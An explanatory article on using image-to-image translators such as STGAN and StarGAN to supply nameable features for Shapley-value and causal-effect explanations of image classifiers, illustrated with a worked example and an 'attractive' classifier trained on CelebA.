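# Image-to-image translation as a source of explanation features for image classifiers

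## What is image-to-image translation, and why use it to explain a classifier?

Image-to-image translation changes some properties of an image and keeps the rest. For example, it can turn a summer landscape into a winter one or add eyeglasses to a portrait. A model trained to do this is called a translator. Researchers in computer vision and graphics built translators mainly for editing pictures, but translators can also help explain an image classifier, a model that assigns images to classes. If a translator adds eyeglasses to a portrait and changes nothing else, any difference between the classifier's outputs on the two portraits is due to the eyeglasses. This test uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs, so it suits black-box classifiers, which people study without looking at their inner workings.

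In *Human-Interpretable Model Explainability on High-Dimensional Data*, De Mijolla, Frye and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to faces. They trained a small neural network to predict which photographs in CelebA, a public collection of celebrity portraits, carry the label "attractive". CelebA also labels other attributes, which are properties of an image, such as eyeglasses or hair colour, that a dataset can record or a model can edit. The network matched the label on 78.7% of the photographs kept out of training, compared with about 51% for always giving the more common answer. De Mijolla and colleagues admit that the label is banal, but they chose it because many other properties influence it, including gender, age and skin tone. Those three should not influence a fair prediction, so someone checking the network would want to know whether they did.

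### What a heat map leaves out

The usual tool for such a check is pixel attribution, which scores each input pixel by its importance to the classifier's output. The scores form a heat map, or saliency map, when laid over the photograph. There are many ways to compute the scores. Gradient methods measure how fast the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Occlusion covers one patch of the image after another and records how much the output falls. Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the output backwards through the network, layer by layer, to the pixels.

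De Mijolla and colleagues ran several of these methods on a single prediction of the attractiveness network and got different maps, and a general user has no obvious way to choose among them. Even matching maps would have been ambiguous, because a bright patch on the cheeks could reflect age, skin tone, gender or make-up. To tell these apart, an explanation has to use explanation features, which are properties that a person can name or recognise, each credited with part of the classifier's output.

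Heat maps work in some cases. The same team trained the same kind of network to detect a slightly open mouth. It reached 91.8% accuracy, and the heat maps highlighted the area around the mouth. This property is confined to one area, so a viewer who sees that area highlighted can guess what about it matters.

*Explaining in Style* (2021), which describes a system for finding the visual properties a classifier depends on, points out that heat maps cannot properly show size or colour, and that they mark where a change would matter without showing what the change should be. If a cat-or-dog classifier relies on pupil size, the map can highlight the eyes, but the viewer still doesn't know whether larger pupils favour "cat" or "dog". The same problem arises with the chest X-rays used in *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022). Pneumonia shows up in them mostly as opacity, a clouding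 of the lung, and a patient learns very little about that from a map that highlights the lungs.

A user study suggests how much this matters in practice. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues asked 64 people to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in 14 new photographs. For each one, participants first studied 12 similar photographs along with the network's answers, and half of the participants also saw heat maps for those examples. Participants predicted correctly 60.7% of the time with maps and 55.1% without. The difference only just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.045), and the study covered one network, one attribution method and two classes, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The maps had a much clearer effect on what people noticed. In the group with maps, 83.9% of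 the features that participants thought the network used were things a map could highlight, such as legs or ears, compared with 54.6% in the group without. Participants with maps also mentioned colour and background less often, but the study could not establish whether the maps had distracted them from properties that mattered to the network.

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes pixel attribution as still one of the dominant forms of visual explanation, but notes that most conventional methods cannot answer comparative questions, such as why a dog is a husky and not a shih-tzu. Some newer methods produce comparative maps that narrow down which regions separate the two breeds, but these maps still only identify regions.

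A direct way to explain why a classifier gave one answer and not another is to show a counterfactual image, which is a changed version of the input that gets a different answer. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) notes that any image that changes the classification will do in principle, but a good one stays close to the original. Closeness isn't enough, because an adversarial example also flips the classifier's answer, but its changes are so slight that a person can barely see them, so it explains nothing to a human viewer. If the original shows a cat, a photograph of an unrelated dog doesn't help either, because it differs in too many ways at once. A useful counterfactual is a realistic picture that differs from the original in a few recognisable ways, which a generative model can produce.

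### How a generative adversarial network makes an image

The translators in the founding work are generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training set.

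Training alternates between the two. First comes a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones, and an update to the discriminator pushes its output up on the real images and down on the generated ones. Then an update to the generator changes its images so that the discriminator's output on them rises. After many rounds the generated images become hard to tell from real ones. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. In symbols, the two networks pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

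$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, over real images $x$ in the first term and over random inputs $z$ in the second. The discriminator makes the sum large by giving real images a probability near 1 and generated images a probability near 0. The generator affects only the second term, which shrinks as $D(G(z))$ grows. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, with networks of unlimited capacity, the generator does best when it reproduces the distribution of the real data exactly, and the discriminator then outputs ½ for every image. A common failure in practice is mode collapse, in which the generator produces nearly the same image whatever its input.

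The list $z$ is a latent code, meaning the numbers a generative model uses to represent an image. A basic GAN only turns a code into an image. To edit an existing photograph, a model must be able to take the photograph as input.

### From paired photographs to chosen attributes

Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*, presented a general method known as pix2pix, after its software. The generator receives an image instead of a purely random input and is trained on matched pairs, such as an outline drawing and the photograph it came from, or a map and an aerial view of the same streets. The discriminator receives the input and output together, so a realistic output counts as fake if it doesn't match the input. A second loss term, with a weight of 100, penalises pixel-by-pixel differences between the output and the real image paired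 with the input.

Both terms contribute. The pixel term alone gives blurry pictures, because the safest guess is an average of all the plausible ones. Using only the adversarial term gives sharp pictures with some spurious detail. Isola and colleagues tested this on street scenes by generating photographs from label maps and then running a separate network on them to recover the labels. The network labelled 42% of pixels correctly when the photographs were generated with the pixel term alone, 57% with the adversarial term alone and 66% with both, compared with 80% on real photographs.

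Matched pairs rarely exist for the properties that matter in explaining a classifier. Nobody has photographs of the same person as a man and as a woman, alike in all other respects. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, removed the need for them. Their method, CycleGAN, learns from two unmatched collections, say horses ($X$) and zebras ($Y$). It trains a generator $G$ that turns horses into zebras and a generator $F$ that turns zebras into horses, each with its own discriminator. The adversarial loss for $G$ has the same form as before, with a horse photograph where the random numbers used to be:

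$$\mathcal{L}_{GAN}(G, D_Y) = \mathbb{E}_{y}[\log D_Y(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log(1 - D_Y(G(x)))]$$

The first term rewards the discriminator $D_Y$ for recognising real zebras, and the second for rejecting translated horses. $G$ trains to make the second term small, and so to produce convincing zebras. But nothing here ties a particular zebra to the horse it came from. A generator could turn every horse into some randomly assigned zebra in a different field and satisfy this loss perfectly. The cycle-consistency loss deals with that by requiring a round trip to end where it started:

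$$\mathcal{L}_{cyc}(G, F) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\lVert F(G(x)) - x \rVert_1\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\lVert G(F(y)) - y \rVert_1\big]$$

The bars with subscript 1 denote the sum of absolute pixel differences. The first term compares a horse with the result of making it a zebra and then a horse again, and the second does the same starting from a zebra. The full loss adds everything up:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{GAN}(G, D_Y) + \mathcal{L}_{GAN}(F, D_X) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{cyc}(G, F)$$

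with $\lambda = 10$, so that faithful round trips weigh heavily. Zhu and colleagues tested each part by removing it. When CycleGAN turned street photographs into label maps, it got 58% of pixels right with the full loss, 53% without the cycle term and 10% without the adversarial terms. The 53% flatters the version without cycles, which had suffered mode collapse and was giving the same label map for every photograph.

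CycleGAN handles colour and texture well but shape badly. When trained to turn dogs into cats, it made only minimal changes. A more important weakness for explanation is that it can make unnecessary changes to an image, as long as the reverse translation can undo them. When it translated Monet's paintings into photographs, it often turned daytime into sunset, and Zhu and colleagues had to add another loss term to preserve the colours. If a translated face also has different lighting, a classifier may be responding to the lighting.

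Translating between classes is also not the same as explaining a classifier. Mertes and colleagues note that a CycleGAN trained on a classifier's two classes learns what distinguishes the classes in the data. The classifier may use only some of those differences, and it also makes mistakes. Running the classifier on the translated images shows whether its prediction changes, but not which difference was responsible, because CycleGAN changes them all together and doesn't let the user choose among them.

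Attribute-conditioned translators let the user choose which attributes to change. With separate models for each pair of image groups, $k$ groups need $k(k-1)$ generators, or twelve for four groups. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *StarGAN*, replaced them with a single generator that receives the image and a label for the desired result, such as "blond, female, young". They trained it on CelebA's 202,599 photographs, using hair colour, gender and age from its 40 labelled attributes. The loss has three parts: an adversarial term for realism, a classification term that penalises an output lacking the requested attributes, and a cycle term in which the same generator translates the result back using the original label. The classification term uses an attribute predictor built into the discriminator, which is separate from the black-box classifier under study.

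*AttGAN* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2017) appeared five days after StarGAN and independently solved the same problem. It has an encoder, which compresses a face into a latent code, and a decoder, which rebuilds a face from the code and a list of desired attributes. The decoder must reproduce the original face when given that face's own attributes, and produce a realistic face with the new attributes when given different ones. AttGAN does not use the round trip. It was partly a response to an earlier method that edited a face by adding a fixed direction to its latent code, the average difference between the codes of faces with and without an attribute. In that method, making a man blond also made him a woman, because most of the blond people in the training photographs were women. This fault, in which an edit changes other properties along with the intended one, is called entanglement.

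StarGAN and AttGAN also made unwanted changes. In *STGAN*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2019) gave both models faces along with the attributes those faces already had, so the correct output was the original image. Blond hair came out blonder, and some women's hair changed length. They attributed this partly to giving the models a full list of target attributes, which doesn't show which ones should change. STGAN therefore takes the difference between the target list and the current one. For a yes-or-no attribute, 1 means add it, −1 means remove it and 0 means leave it unchanged. If every value is 0, the model must return the original image.

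Another part of the problem is how much of the original image the model copies. A decoder that works from a heavily compressed code loses fine detail. Extra connections that carry detail straight from the encoder to the decoder restore it. But when Liu and colleagues added several of these connections to AttGAN, its reconstructions became sharper and its edits less successful. STGAN puts a filter on the connections that adapts the copied detail to the attributes being changed.

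These translators date from 2016 to 2019. Diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise in many small steps, have since become a main tool for this kind of editing. For the attractiveness network, de Mijolla and colleagues used a pre-trained STGAN, so the only attributes they could vary by name were those in its training labels.

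## How does a model that only edits images supply features that can be scored?

STGAN takes a photograph and an editing request and returns another photograph. It doesn't output a list of feature values such as "age 0.8, eyeglasses 0, smile 0.3", but any method that divides a classifier's output among features needs those features first. De Mijolla and colleagues address this with two modules, one that supplies the features and one that scores them. The scoring module only needs pictures that combine some features from one image with the rest from another, and a translator such as STGAN can make those.

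The method scores features with the Shapley value, a formula from cooperative game theory that divides a team's earnings among its players. Here the players are features and the earnings are the classifier's output. The formula compares coalitions, which are sets of features held at the explained image's values while the others vary, and $n$ features form $2^n$ coalitions. STGAN's 13 attributes, plus one extra feature for everything the labels miss, make 14 features and 16,384 coalitions. A colour photograph of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers, and if each were a feature, the number of coalitions would have almost 15,000 digits. The first module therefore has to keep the features few as well as recognisable.

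### Explicit and implicit features

The more obvious way to supply features is to compute them. An encoder turns an image $x$ into a short list of numbers $z(x)$, and a decoder turns such a list back into an image, $\tilde{x}(z)$. Suppose the list has one number for age, one for eyeglasses and one for lighting. To put the age of $x$ into another photograph $x'$, take the age number from $z(x)$ and the other two from $z(x')$, and decode the mixed list:

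$$\tilde{x}\big(z_S(x) \sqcup z_{\bar S}(x')\big)$$

Here $S$ is the set of features taken from $x$, $\bar S$ is the set of all the others, and $\sqcup$ joins the two parts into one list.

Some encoders are plain formulas, such as the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradations to fine ripples, and can be reversed exactly. De Mijolla and colleagues used it to compare two classifiers of small photographs, one ordinary and one trained to resist adversarial examples. The ordinary classifier relied on fine ripples that people barely notice, while the resistant one relied on large-scale structure. When a slight perturbation changed the ordinary classifier's answer on one photograph from "horse" to "ship", they used the scores to trace the mistake to the fine ripples.

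There is no formula for age, so a model has to learn the encoder. De Mijolla and colleagues used variational autoencoders, which are encoder-decoder pairs whose latent codes follow a simple random distribution. They chose versions that push each number in the code towards representing a single property. These models need no labels, but someone has to vary a number and look at the decoded pictures to learn what it stands for. One number can also end up encoding two properties, as happened with stroke thickness and hole size in their model of handwritten digits.

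A translator offers another route. In the expression above, $z(x)$ and $z(x')$ appear only inside the decoder. The classifier never receives them and the scoring module never reads them, since both work with the finished picture. If a model can go straight from $x$ to "$x$ with the eyeglasses of $x'$", nobody has to compute $z$ at all, and it survives only as notation for the properties that the translator can change. De Mijolla and colleagues call this an implicit representation. (STGAN does contain an encoder, but the encoder's output is a set of grids of numbers with no separate entry for age.)

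The implicit route also has drawbacks. STGAN needs labelled photographs, and CelebA's labels are yes-or-no, so a feature such as "young" has only two values in the calculation, even though age is continuous.

### How STGAN carries out a request

Five of the 13 attributes concern the hair on the head (baldness, bangs, and black, brown or blond colour), and two concern the mustache and beard. The rest are eyeglasses, bushy eyebrows, pale skin, a slightly open mouth, gender and youth. If $att_s$ stands for a photograph's current labels (the source) and $att_t$ for the desired ones (the target), STGAN's generator $G$ produces the edited picture

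$$\hat{y} = G(x,\; att_t - att_s)$$

Suppose $x$ shows a young man without eyeglasses and $x'$ shows an older woman with them. The difference list that gives the man only her eyeglasses has a 1 for eyeglasses and a 0 for the other twelve entries. Changing the entry for "young" from 0 to −1 makes him older as well.

Five layers then shrink the photograph step by step to a 4 by 4 grid, and five more build the edited picture from it. STGAN filters the copied detail at four of these levels, using a selective transfer unit at each. Each unit uses the detail at its own level, the difference list and a signal from the level below to compute gates. These are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much detail passes through unchanged and how much the unit rewrites. When the request is for eyeglasses, good gates would keep the background unchanged and let the units rewrite the area around the eyes.

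Liu and colleagues trained the generator on three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathcal{L}_{adv} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{att} + 100\,\lVert x - G(x, 0)\rVert_1$$

The first two terms work as in StarGAN: $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ makes the output realistic, and $\mathcal{L}_{att}$ makes it show the requested attributes. The last term trains the model to return the original image when the request is empty. A real edit has no correct image to compare with, so no loss directly measures whether the rest of the face stayed the same. STGAN learns to preserve faces by training on empty requests, and its gates help it do so during real edits.

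STGAN reproduces an image well when asked to change nothing. Liu and colleagues report a signal-to-noise ratio of 31.67 decibels for it and 24.07 for AttGAN, which implies that its squared pixel error is less than a fifth of AttGAN's. Its results vary more when it has to change an attribute. Liu and colleagues asked people to pick the best of three edits, by STGAN, AttGAN and StarGAN, considering whether the attribute had changed, how good the picture looked and how well it kept the person's identity. STGAN won 76% of the comparisons for baldness and 71% for gender, but only 51% for eyeglasses and 48% for bangs. These judgements are relative, so they don't show how often an edit was good enough for explaining a classifier.

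### The Shapley value and the value function

Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the class of interest, and let $T_S(x, x')$ be the picture that has the features in $S$ from the explained image $x$ and all others from $x'$. The value of a coalition is the average output on such pictures, over other images $x'$ drawn from the dataset:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[f(T_S(x, x'))\big]$$

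If $S$ is empty, every feature comes from $x'$, and $v$ is the classifier's average output on the dataset. If $S$ contains every feature, the picture is $x$ and $v$ is the output to be explained. The scores divide up the difference between these two. Feature $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ features and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The bracket is the change in average output when feature $i$ joins the coalition $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. So $\phi_i$ is what the feature adds on joining, averaged over every order in which the features could join.

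This is the only rule that meets all four of the following conditions. The scores add up to the whole difference. Features that behave identically get equal scores, and a feature that never changes the value gets zero. If two games are added together, their scores add too. De Mijolla and colleagues see explicit conditions like these as an advantage over heat maps.

### The unlabelled remainder

Thirteen labels leave out most of the differences between photographs, including pose, lighting, background, clothes and the shape of the face. If the calculation ignored these, every picture it used would show the same person in the same place, and the scores couldn't account for the difference between the classifier's output for this person and its average output. De Mijolla and colleagues therefore add a feature, the unlabelled remainder, for everything the labelled attributes don't cover.

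No translator can take a request to change everything in $x$ except age, hair and eyeglasses, but the same picture can be made by drawing another photograph $x'$ and editing those labelled attributes to match $x$. In practice, the remainder is the image's index in the dataset, which determines the photograph the editing starts from. If the remainder belongs to the coalition, the editing starts from $x$, and the attributes outside the coalition change to match $x'$. If it doesn't, the editing starts from $x'$, and the attributes inside the coalition change to match $x$.

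A large score for the remainder means that something unlabelled matters, but doesn't show what it is. The score can also include the effects of editing errors. If STGAN leaves a trace of the eyeglasses it should have removed, that trace is treated as part of the starting photograph, so its effect counts towards the remainder.

### A worked example

This example, with invented numbers, uses three features: youth (A), eyeglasses (G) and the remainder (R). The input is a portrait $x$ of a young person without eyeglasses, and the classifier gives it a 0.80 probability of being "attractive".

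| Coalition | Picture the classifier receives | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| none | $x'$ unchanged | 0.50 |
| A | $x'$ with the age of $x$ | 0.62 |
| G | $x'$ with eyeglasses as in $x$ | 0.55 |
| R | $x$ with the age and eyeglasses of $x'$ | 0.60 |
| A, G | $x'$ with age and eyeglasses as in $x$ | 0.65 |
| A, R | $x$ with the eyeglasses of $x'$ | 0.78 |
| G, R | $x$ with the age of $x'$ | 0.66 |
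| A, G, R | $x$ unchanged | 0.80 |

Three features can join in six orders. In the order A, G, R the value rises from 0.50 to 0.62, then to 0.65, then to 0.80, so youth adds 0.12, eyeglasses 0.03 and the remainder 0.15. The other orders work the same way:

| Order of joining | A adds | G adds | R adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, G, R | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| A, R, G | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| G, A, R | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
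| G, R, A | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| R, A, G | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| R, G, A | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.133 | 0.038 | 0.128 |

Before rounding, the averages sum to 0.30, the difference between this portrait's 0.80 and the dataset's 0.50. Youth contributes between 0.10 and 0.18, depending on what was added before it, so a score computed from a single order would depend on the order chosen. It contributes most when added immediately after the remainder, so this classifier responds more to youth on this person's face than on an average one.

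### Sampling, and scores for a whole dataset

With 14 features and many thousands of possible $x'$, such a table has too many cells to compute in full, so the usual approach is to sample. Each sample uses a random feature order and a random $x'$. The editor makes one picture just before feature $i$ joins and one just after, and the classifier runs on both. On average, the differences between its two outputs equal the Shapley value. De Mijolla and colleagues used 5,000 samples for the CelebA scores and reported the standard error of each. If single differences had a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error would be about 0.003. This measures only the variation from random sampling. An editor that always adds the wrong kind of eyeglasses would shift the average without increasing the standard error.

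A score for one photograph is local. To describe the classifier's general behaviour, de Mijolla and colleagues average the local scores over the dataset, each time explaining the probability that the classifier gives to the photograph's true label $y$. These global scores $\Phi_i$ obey a sum rule:

$$\sum_i \Phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[f_y(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x'}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[f_y(x')\big]$$

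The first term is the average probability given to the correct label, which equals the expected accuracy of picking labels at random according to the classifier's probabilities. The second term is the same quantity after randomly shuffling the labels across images. It depends only on how common each class is and how often the classifier predicts it. The "attractive" label splits CelebA 51 to 49, which puts this baseline near 0.50. If the correct label received an average probability of 0.70, the global scores would sum to 0.20. Subtracting 50% from the 78.7% accuracy would not give this sum, because that accuracy counts the more probable label as the classifier's answer, however small the margin.

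A global score is therefore a share of accuracy and has no direction. A large score for gender means that gender helps the classifier match the labels, but only the local scores or the edited pictures can show which gender the classifier favours.

### Switching one attribute at a time

A simpler score does without coalitions. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the causal concept effect of a yes-or-no property $C$ on a classifier $f$ as

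$$\text{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(I) \mid do(C=1)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(I) \mid do(C=0)\big]$$

where $I$ is an image. The "do" means that someone sets $C$ and leaves the rest alone, which is different from picking out images that happen to have $C$. Goyal and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which cars and bicycles tend to appear together. A bicycle detector will have higher outputs on photographs with cars even if it ignores cars completely, simply because more of those photographs contain bicycles. If the cars were edited out, its output would hardly move.

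Goyal and colleagues tested the idea on drawings of bars, where they could change the colour exactly. A network learned to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. When 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones were red, the true effect of colour on the network's output was 0.00, but comparing its outputs on red and green bars gave 0.21. When 99% of the horizontal bars and 1% of the vertical ones were red, the true effect was 0.58 and the same comparison gave 1.00. They then estimated the effect with a variational autoencoder that took colour as an input. Decoding random latent codes in both colours gave 0.02 and 0.59, close to the true effects. Encoding a real drawing and decoding it in the other colour gave 0.00 and 0.30. This second method missed about half of the larger effect, but only it can explain a particular image.

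On CelebA they had no exact intervention, so they used StarGAN's changes of hair colour as a stand-in. For a gender classifier trained on photographs in which 99% of the women and 1% of the men were blond, the estimated effect of blond hair was 0.52 with StarGAN, 0.59 and 0.51 with the two autoencoder versions, and 0.75 with the plain comparison. The agreement between StarGAN and the autoencoders is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than the results on the bars, because every estimate of the intervention comes from a generative model that could have learnt the same bias. The StarGAN figure is also an early example of explaining a classifier by image translation, using the simplest possible score.

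Goyal and colleagues add two checks that would suit any translator. Switching the class label should have a large effect, and in their test with coloured digits the effect was 0.152 on a scale that ends at 0.2. Switching a meaningless dummy property should have no effect, and the measured effect was 0.003. A model that fails either check is probably giving wrong estimates, but one that passes both may still be wrong about other properties.

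In the worked example, taking the age from $x'$ while everything else stays as in $x$ lowers the average output from 0.80 to 0.66. This drop of 0.14 is smaller than the effect of switching youth off, because some of the photographs $x'$ also show young people, and for those nothing changes. If half of them show young people, the output on the aged portrait must be 0.52, since 0.80 and 0.52 average to 0.66. Switching youth off would then lower the output by 0.28, twice the drop used at that step of the Shapley calculation.

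The switch is the better score for finding out whether looking older would change the output, and by how much. It needs only one edit per photograph and doesn't depend on the order in which features join. But switches don't add up to the output when features interact, so they can't show what share of a prediction the named attributes account for. Effects can also cancel out when averaged over many photographs, for instance if eyeglasses raise the output for men and lower it for women.

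### Combinations that never occur

Both kinds of score assume that one feature can change while the others stay fixed. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, show how this fails on a dataset whose third column is the product of the first two. Replacing the third value with one from another row produces a row that cannot exist. The classifier was never trained on such rows, so its output on them has little to do with how it treats real ones, but that output still enters the scores. Kumar and colleagues also cite an attack that exploits this, in which a classifier discriminates on real data but not on the impossible rows, so that its Shapley values look fair.

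The problem is worse with pixels, because mixing the pixels of two photographs gives a patchwork. A good translator reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Its output looks like a photograph, but the attributes still come from two people, and the value function combines them whether or not they go together. A coalition can combine a bald head with bangs, a mustache with no beard, or black hair with blond hair if each colour counts as a separate feature. STGAN will produce an image for each of these combinations, and the classifier's output for that image counts in the average.

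Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, proposed a general remedy. (The data manifold is the region of possible inputs where realistic data lie.) Instead of averaging over all $x'$, they average only over those that agree with $x$ on the coalition's features:

$$v_{on}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x') \mid x'_S = x_S\big]$$

They tested it on artificial data for which the right explanation was known. Each data point had 20 numbers, all noisy readings of the same hidden 0 or 1, except that in 1% of the points the first five readings were reversed. A detector identified these outliers without error, so a correct explanation should give the five largest scores to the reversed readings. The ordinary value function failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, because the mixing combined readings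 of 0 with readings of 1 and created new outliers. The conditional value function made far fewer errors.

Global scores can also be misleading. In another artificial dataset, sicker patients got more treatment and died more often, although treatment slightly lowered the risk of death at any given severity. The ordinary calculation gave treatment a negative global score, which would mean that knowing the treatment made the predictions worse.

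Most data has too few exact matches to average over, so Frye and colleagues offer two ways to learn the conditional values. One is a generative model that fills in the missing features plausibly. The other is a second network, trained to predict the classifier's output from an incomplete input. The second method was more accurate on all four datasets tested and needed about a tenth as many runs of the classifier, but it must be retrained for each classifier.

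A drawback of this remedy is that a conditional score can credit a feature the classifier does not use, if that feature is correlated with one it does use. Frye and colleagues consider this a strength. They trained a network to predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000, then adjusted it so that changing the recorded sex had almost no effect. The adjusted network gave the same answer as the original for more than 98.5% of people. Its ordinary score for sex fell to zero, but the conditional score stayed about the same, revealing a bias that now operated through other columns. Kumar and colleagues report that other researchers find it paradoxical to credit an input that has no effect. They call the choice between the two scores a catch-22, because the ordinary score introduces impossible data and the conditional score requires a model of how all the features depend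 on one another.

For image attributes, the drawbacks of conditional values seem to outweigh the benefits. The conditional value of youth is the classifier's average output on real photographs of young people. Computing it requires no editing, so the translator would be unused, and the score would repeat the mistake of comparing red bars with green ones. The remainder would also stop working as a separate feature, because it identifies the photograph and therefore determines the person's age and eyeglasses. Every coalition containing it would have the value 0.80 in the worked example. De Mijolla and colleagues, whose two lead authors also wrote the paper on the data manifold, kept the ordinary average for images.

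Researchers still disagree about the general case. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard and leaves the other aside. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out that the two agree only when the features are independent, and argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions. The choice depends on what someone wants to know. An edited picture is needed to test whether a particular person's output would change if they looked older, while real photographs with labels are enough to show whether the classifier treats older people differently by any route at all.

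### The choice of reference

Shapley values, as usually calculated, explain how a model's output for one input differs from its average output. Kumar and colleagues object that people usually ask why one thing happened instead of another particular thing. The average is often a poor choice for that other thing because there may be no input that produces it. For example, if a classifier gives nearly every face a score of either 0.1 or 0.9, the average could be 0.5 even though almost no face gets that score.

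The scores also depend on which photographs make up the reference. In the worked example, the classifier's output for the portrait is 0.80 when young and 0.52 when aged. If half of the reference photographs show young people, youth adds 0.14 when it joins last. If 90% of them do, it adds only 0.028, even though the classifier and the portrait are the same. De Mijolla and colleagues draw $x'$ from CelebA, so their scores describe what sets a face apart from those of other celebrities, and the same classifier would get different scores against passport photographs.

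Lahiri, Alipour and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Counterfactuals With Shapley Values To Explain Image Models*, replace the average with a single picture. They generate a face, edit five attributes together to get a second face, and use Shapley values to divide the difference between the classifier's two outputs among the attributes. For each coalition of attributes, they edit only those attributes and leave the rest of the face unchanged. In one example, the attractiveness output fell from 0.73 to 0.12 when the edit made the person balder, older and more masculine, with less make-up and less blond hair. Baldness accounted for 0.34 of the drop and age for 0.28, while the more masculine appearance raised the output by 0.07.

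The comparison is clear because a viewer can see both faces, and no remainder is needed because both start from the same face. But someone has to choose the second face, and the scores depend on that choice. Lahiri and colleagues show only four pairs and leave for future work the problem that editing one attribute may also change correlated ones.

It is less clear whether such choices matter to the people who read the scores. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value that differ in how they fill in absent features. In 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, no version made decisions more accurate than they were without an explanation, though explanations did make participants more confident. However, the cases were rows of financial and health data, and a bar chart of such columns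 may be harder to use than an edited face.

### When a single score misleads

Even with perfect edits and an agreed reference, the scores would still depend on how finely someone divides up the features. If features A and B have $v(\text{none}) = 0.50$, $v(A) = v(B) = 0.60$ and $v(AB) = 0.80$, each gets a score of 0.15. If B is then listed twice, under two names that always go together, the formulas that Kumar and colleagues derive for the conditional version give A 0.167 and each copy of B 0.067, or 0.133 together. A now seems to matter more than B, although the classifier is the same. CelebA's attributes overlap in this way, with three labels for hair colour and two for facial hair, so small differences in rank between them mean little.

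Interactions between features cause another problem. If a model multiplies several independent features, each with an average of zero, every feature gets the same score, even if one value is far larger than the others. The output differs from zero only when all the features are included, so the formula splits the credit equally. Kumar and colleagues trace this to the condition that a feature's score in the sum of two games must equal the sum of its scores in each game, which game theorists adopted partly for mathematical convenience.

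A high score also doesn't show which change to the input would raise the output. Kumar and colleagues use a model with a single input, $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, whose average output is 0. At $x = 1$ the input gets a score of 2, but increasing $x$ would lower the output, which is already at its maximum. A translator makes the effect of a change easy to check, because it can produce the changed image and the classifier can be run on it. De Mijolla and colleagues did this for CelebA and printed the classifier's output under a series of edited faces for each attribute. The attributes with high scores were also the ones whose edits changed the output most.

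Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, extend this criticism with small models in which the only feature that matters gets a score of zero. One model has two yes-or-no inputs. If the first is 1, the output is 1 whatever the second is. If the first is 0, the output is 1.5 when the second is 1 and −0.5 when the second is 0. When both inputs are 1, the first guarantees the output. But it contributes 0.25 when it is added first and −0.25 when it is added second, so its score is 0, while the second input gets 0.25.

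Létoffé and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in the value function. They propose one that equals 1 if fixing a coalition's features guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't, which would give the first input all the credit here. One could defend the ordinary value function on the grounds that the second input matters whenever the first is 0, and that the average includes those cases on purpose. Either way, a score of zero can mean that a feature has no effect or that its effects cancel out. When there are only a few attributes, publishing the coalition values or the edited pictures next to the scores is a practical way to tell these cases apart.

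## What has the method found about classifiers of faces?

De Mijolla and colleagues found that gender had the largest global influence on their "attractive" classifier, followed by attributes such as age, eyeglasses and blond hair. The classifier was a small network with three convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, and two dense layers, which combine them. It was trained only on pixels and "attractive" labels, so it had picked up gender from the faces themselves.

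The labels make this result likely. In *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, Park and He (2026) audited the whole dataset. They grouped the other 39 attributes into seven clusters, each made up of attributes that tend to occur together, and assigned each photograph to the cluster it matched best. In the cluster that combines youth, make-up, jewellery and smiling, about 75% of the women and 28% of the men are labelled "attractive". Women are given this label more often than men in six of the seven clusters. (CelebA's label "Male" records how a person looked to whoever labelled the photograph, not their sex or how they identify.) A network trained to match the "attractive" labels gains accuracy by recognising gender, and the global scores divide up that accuracy.

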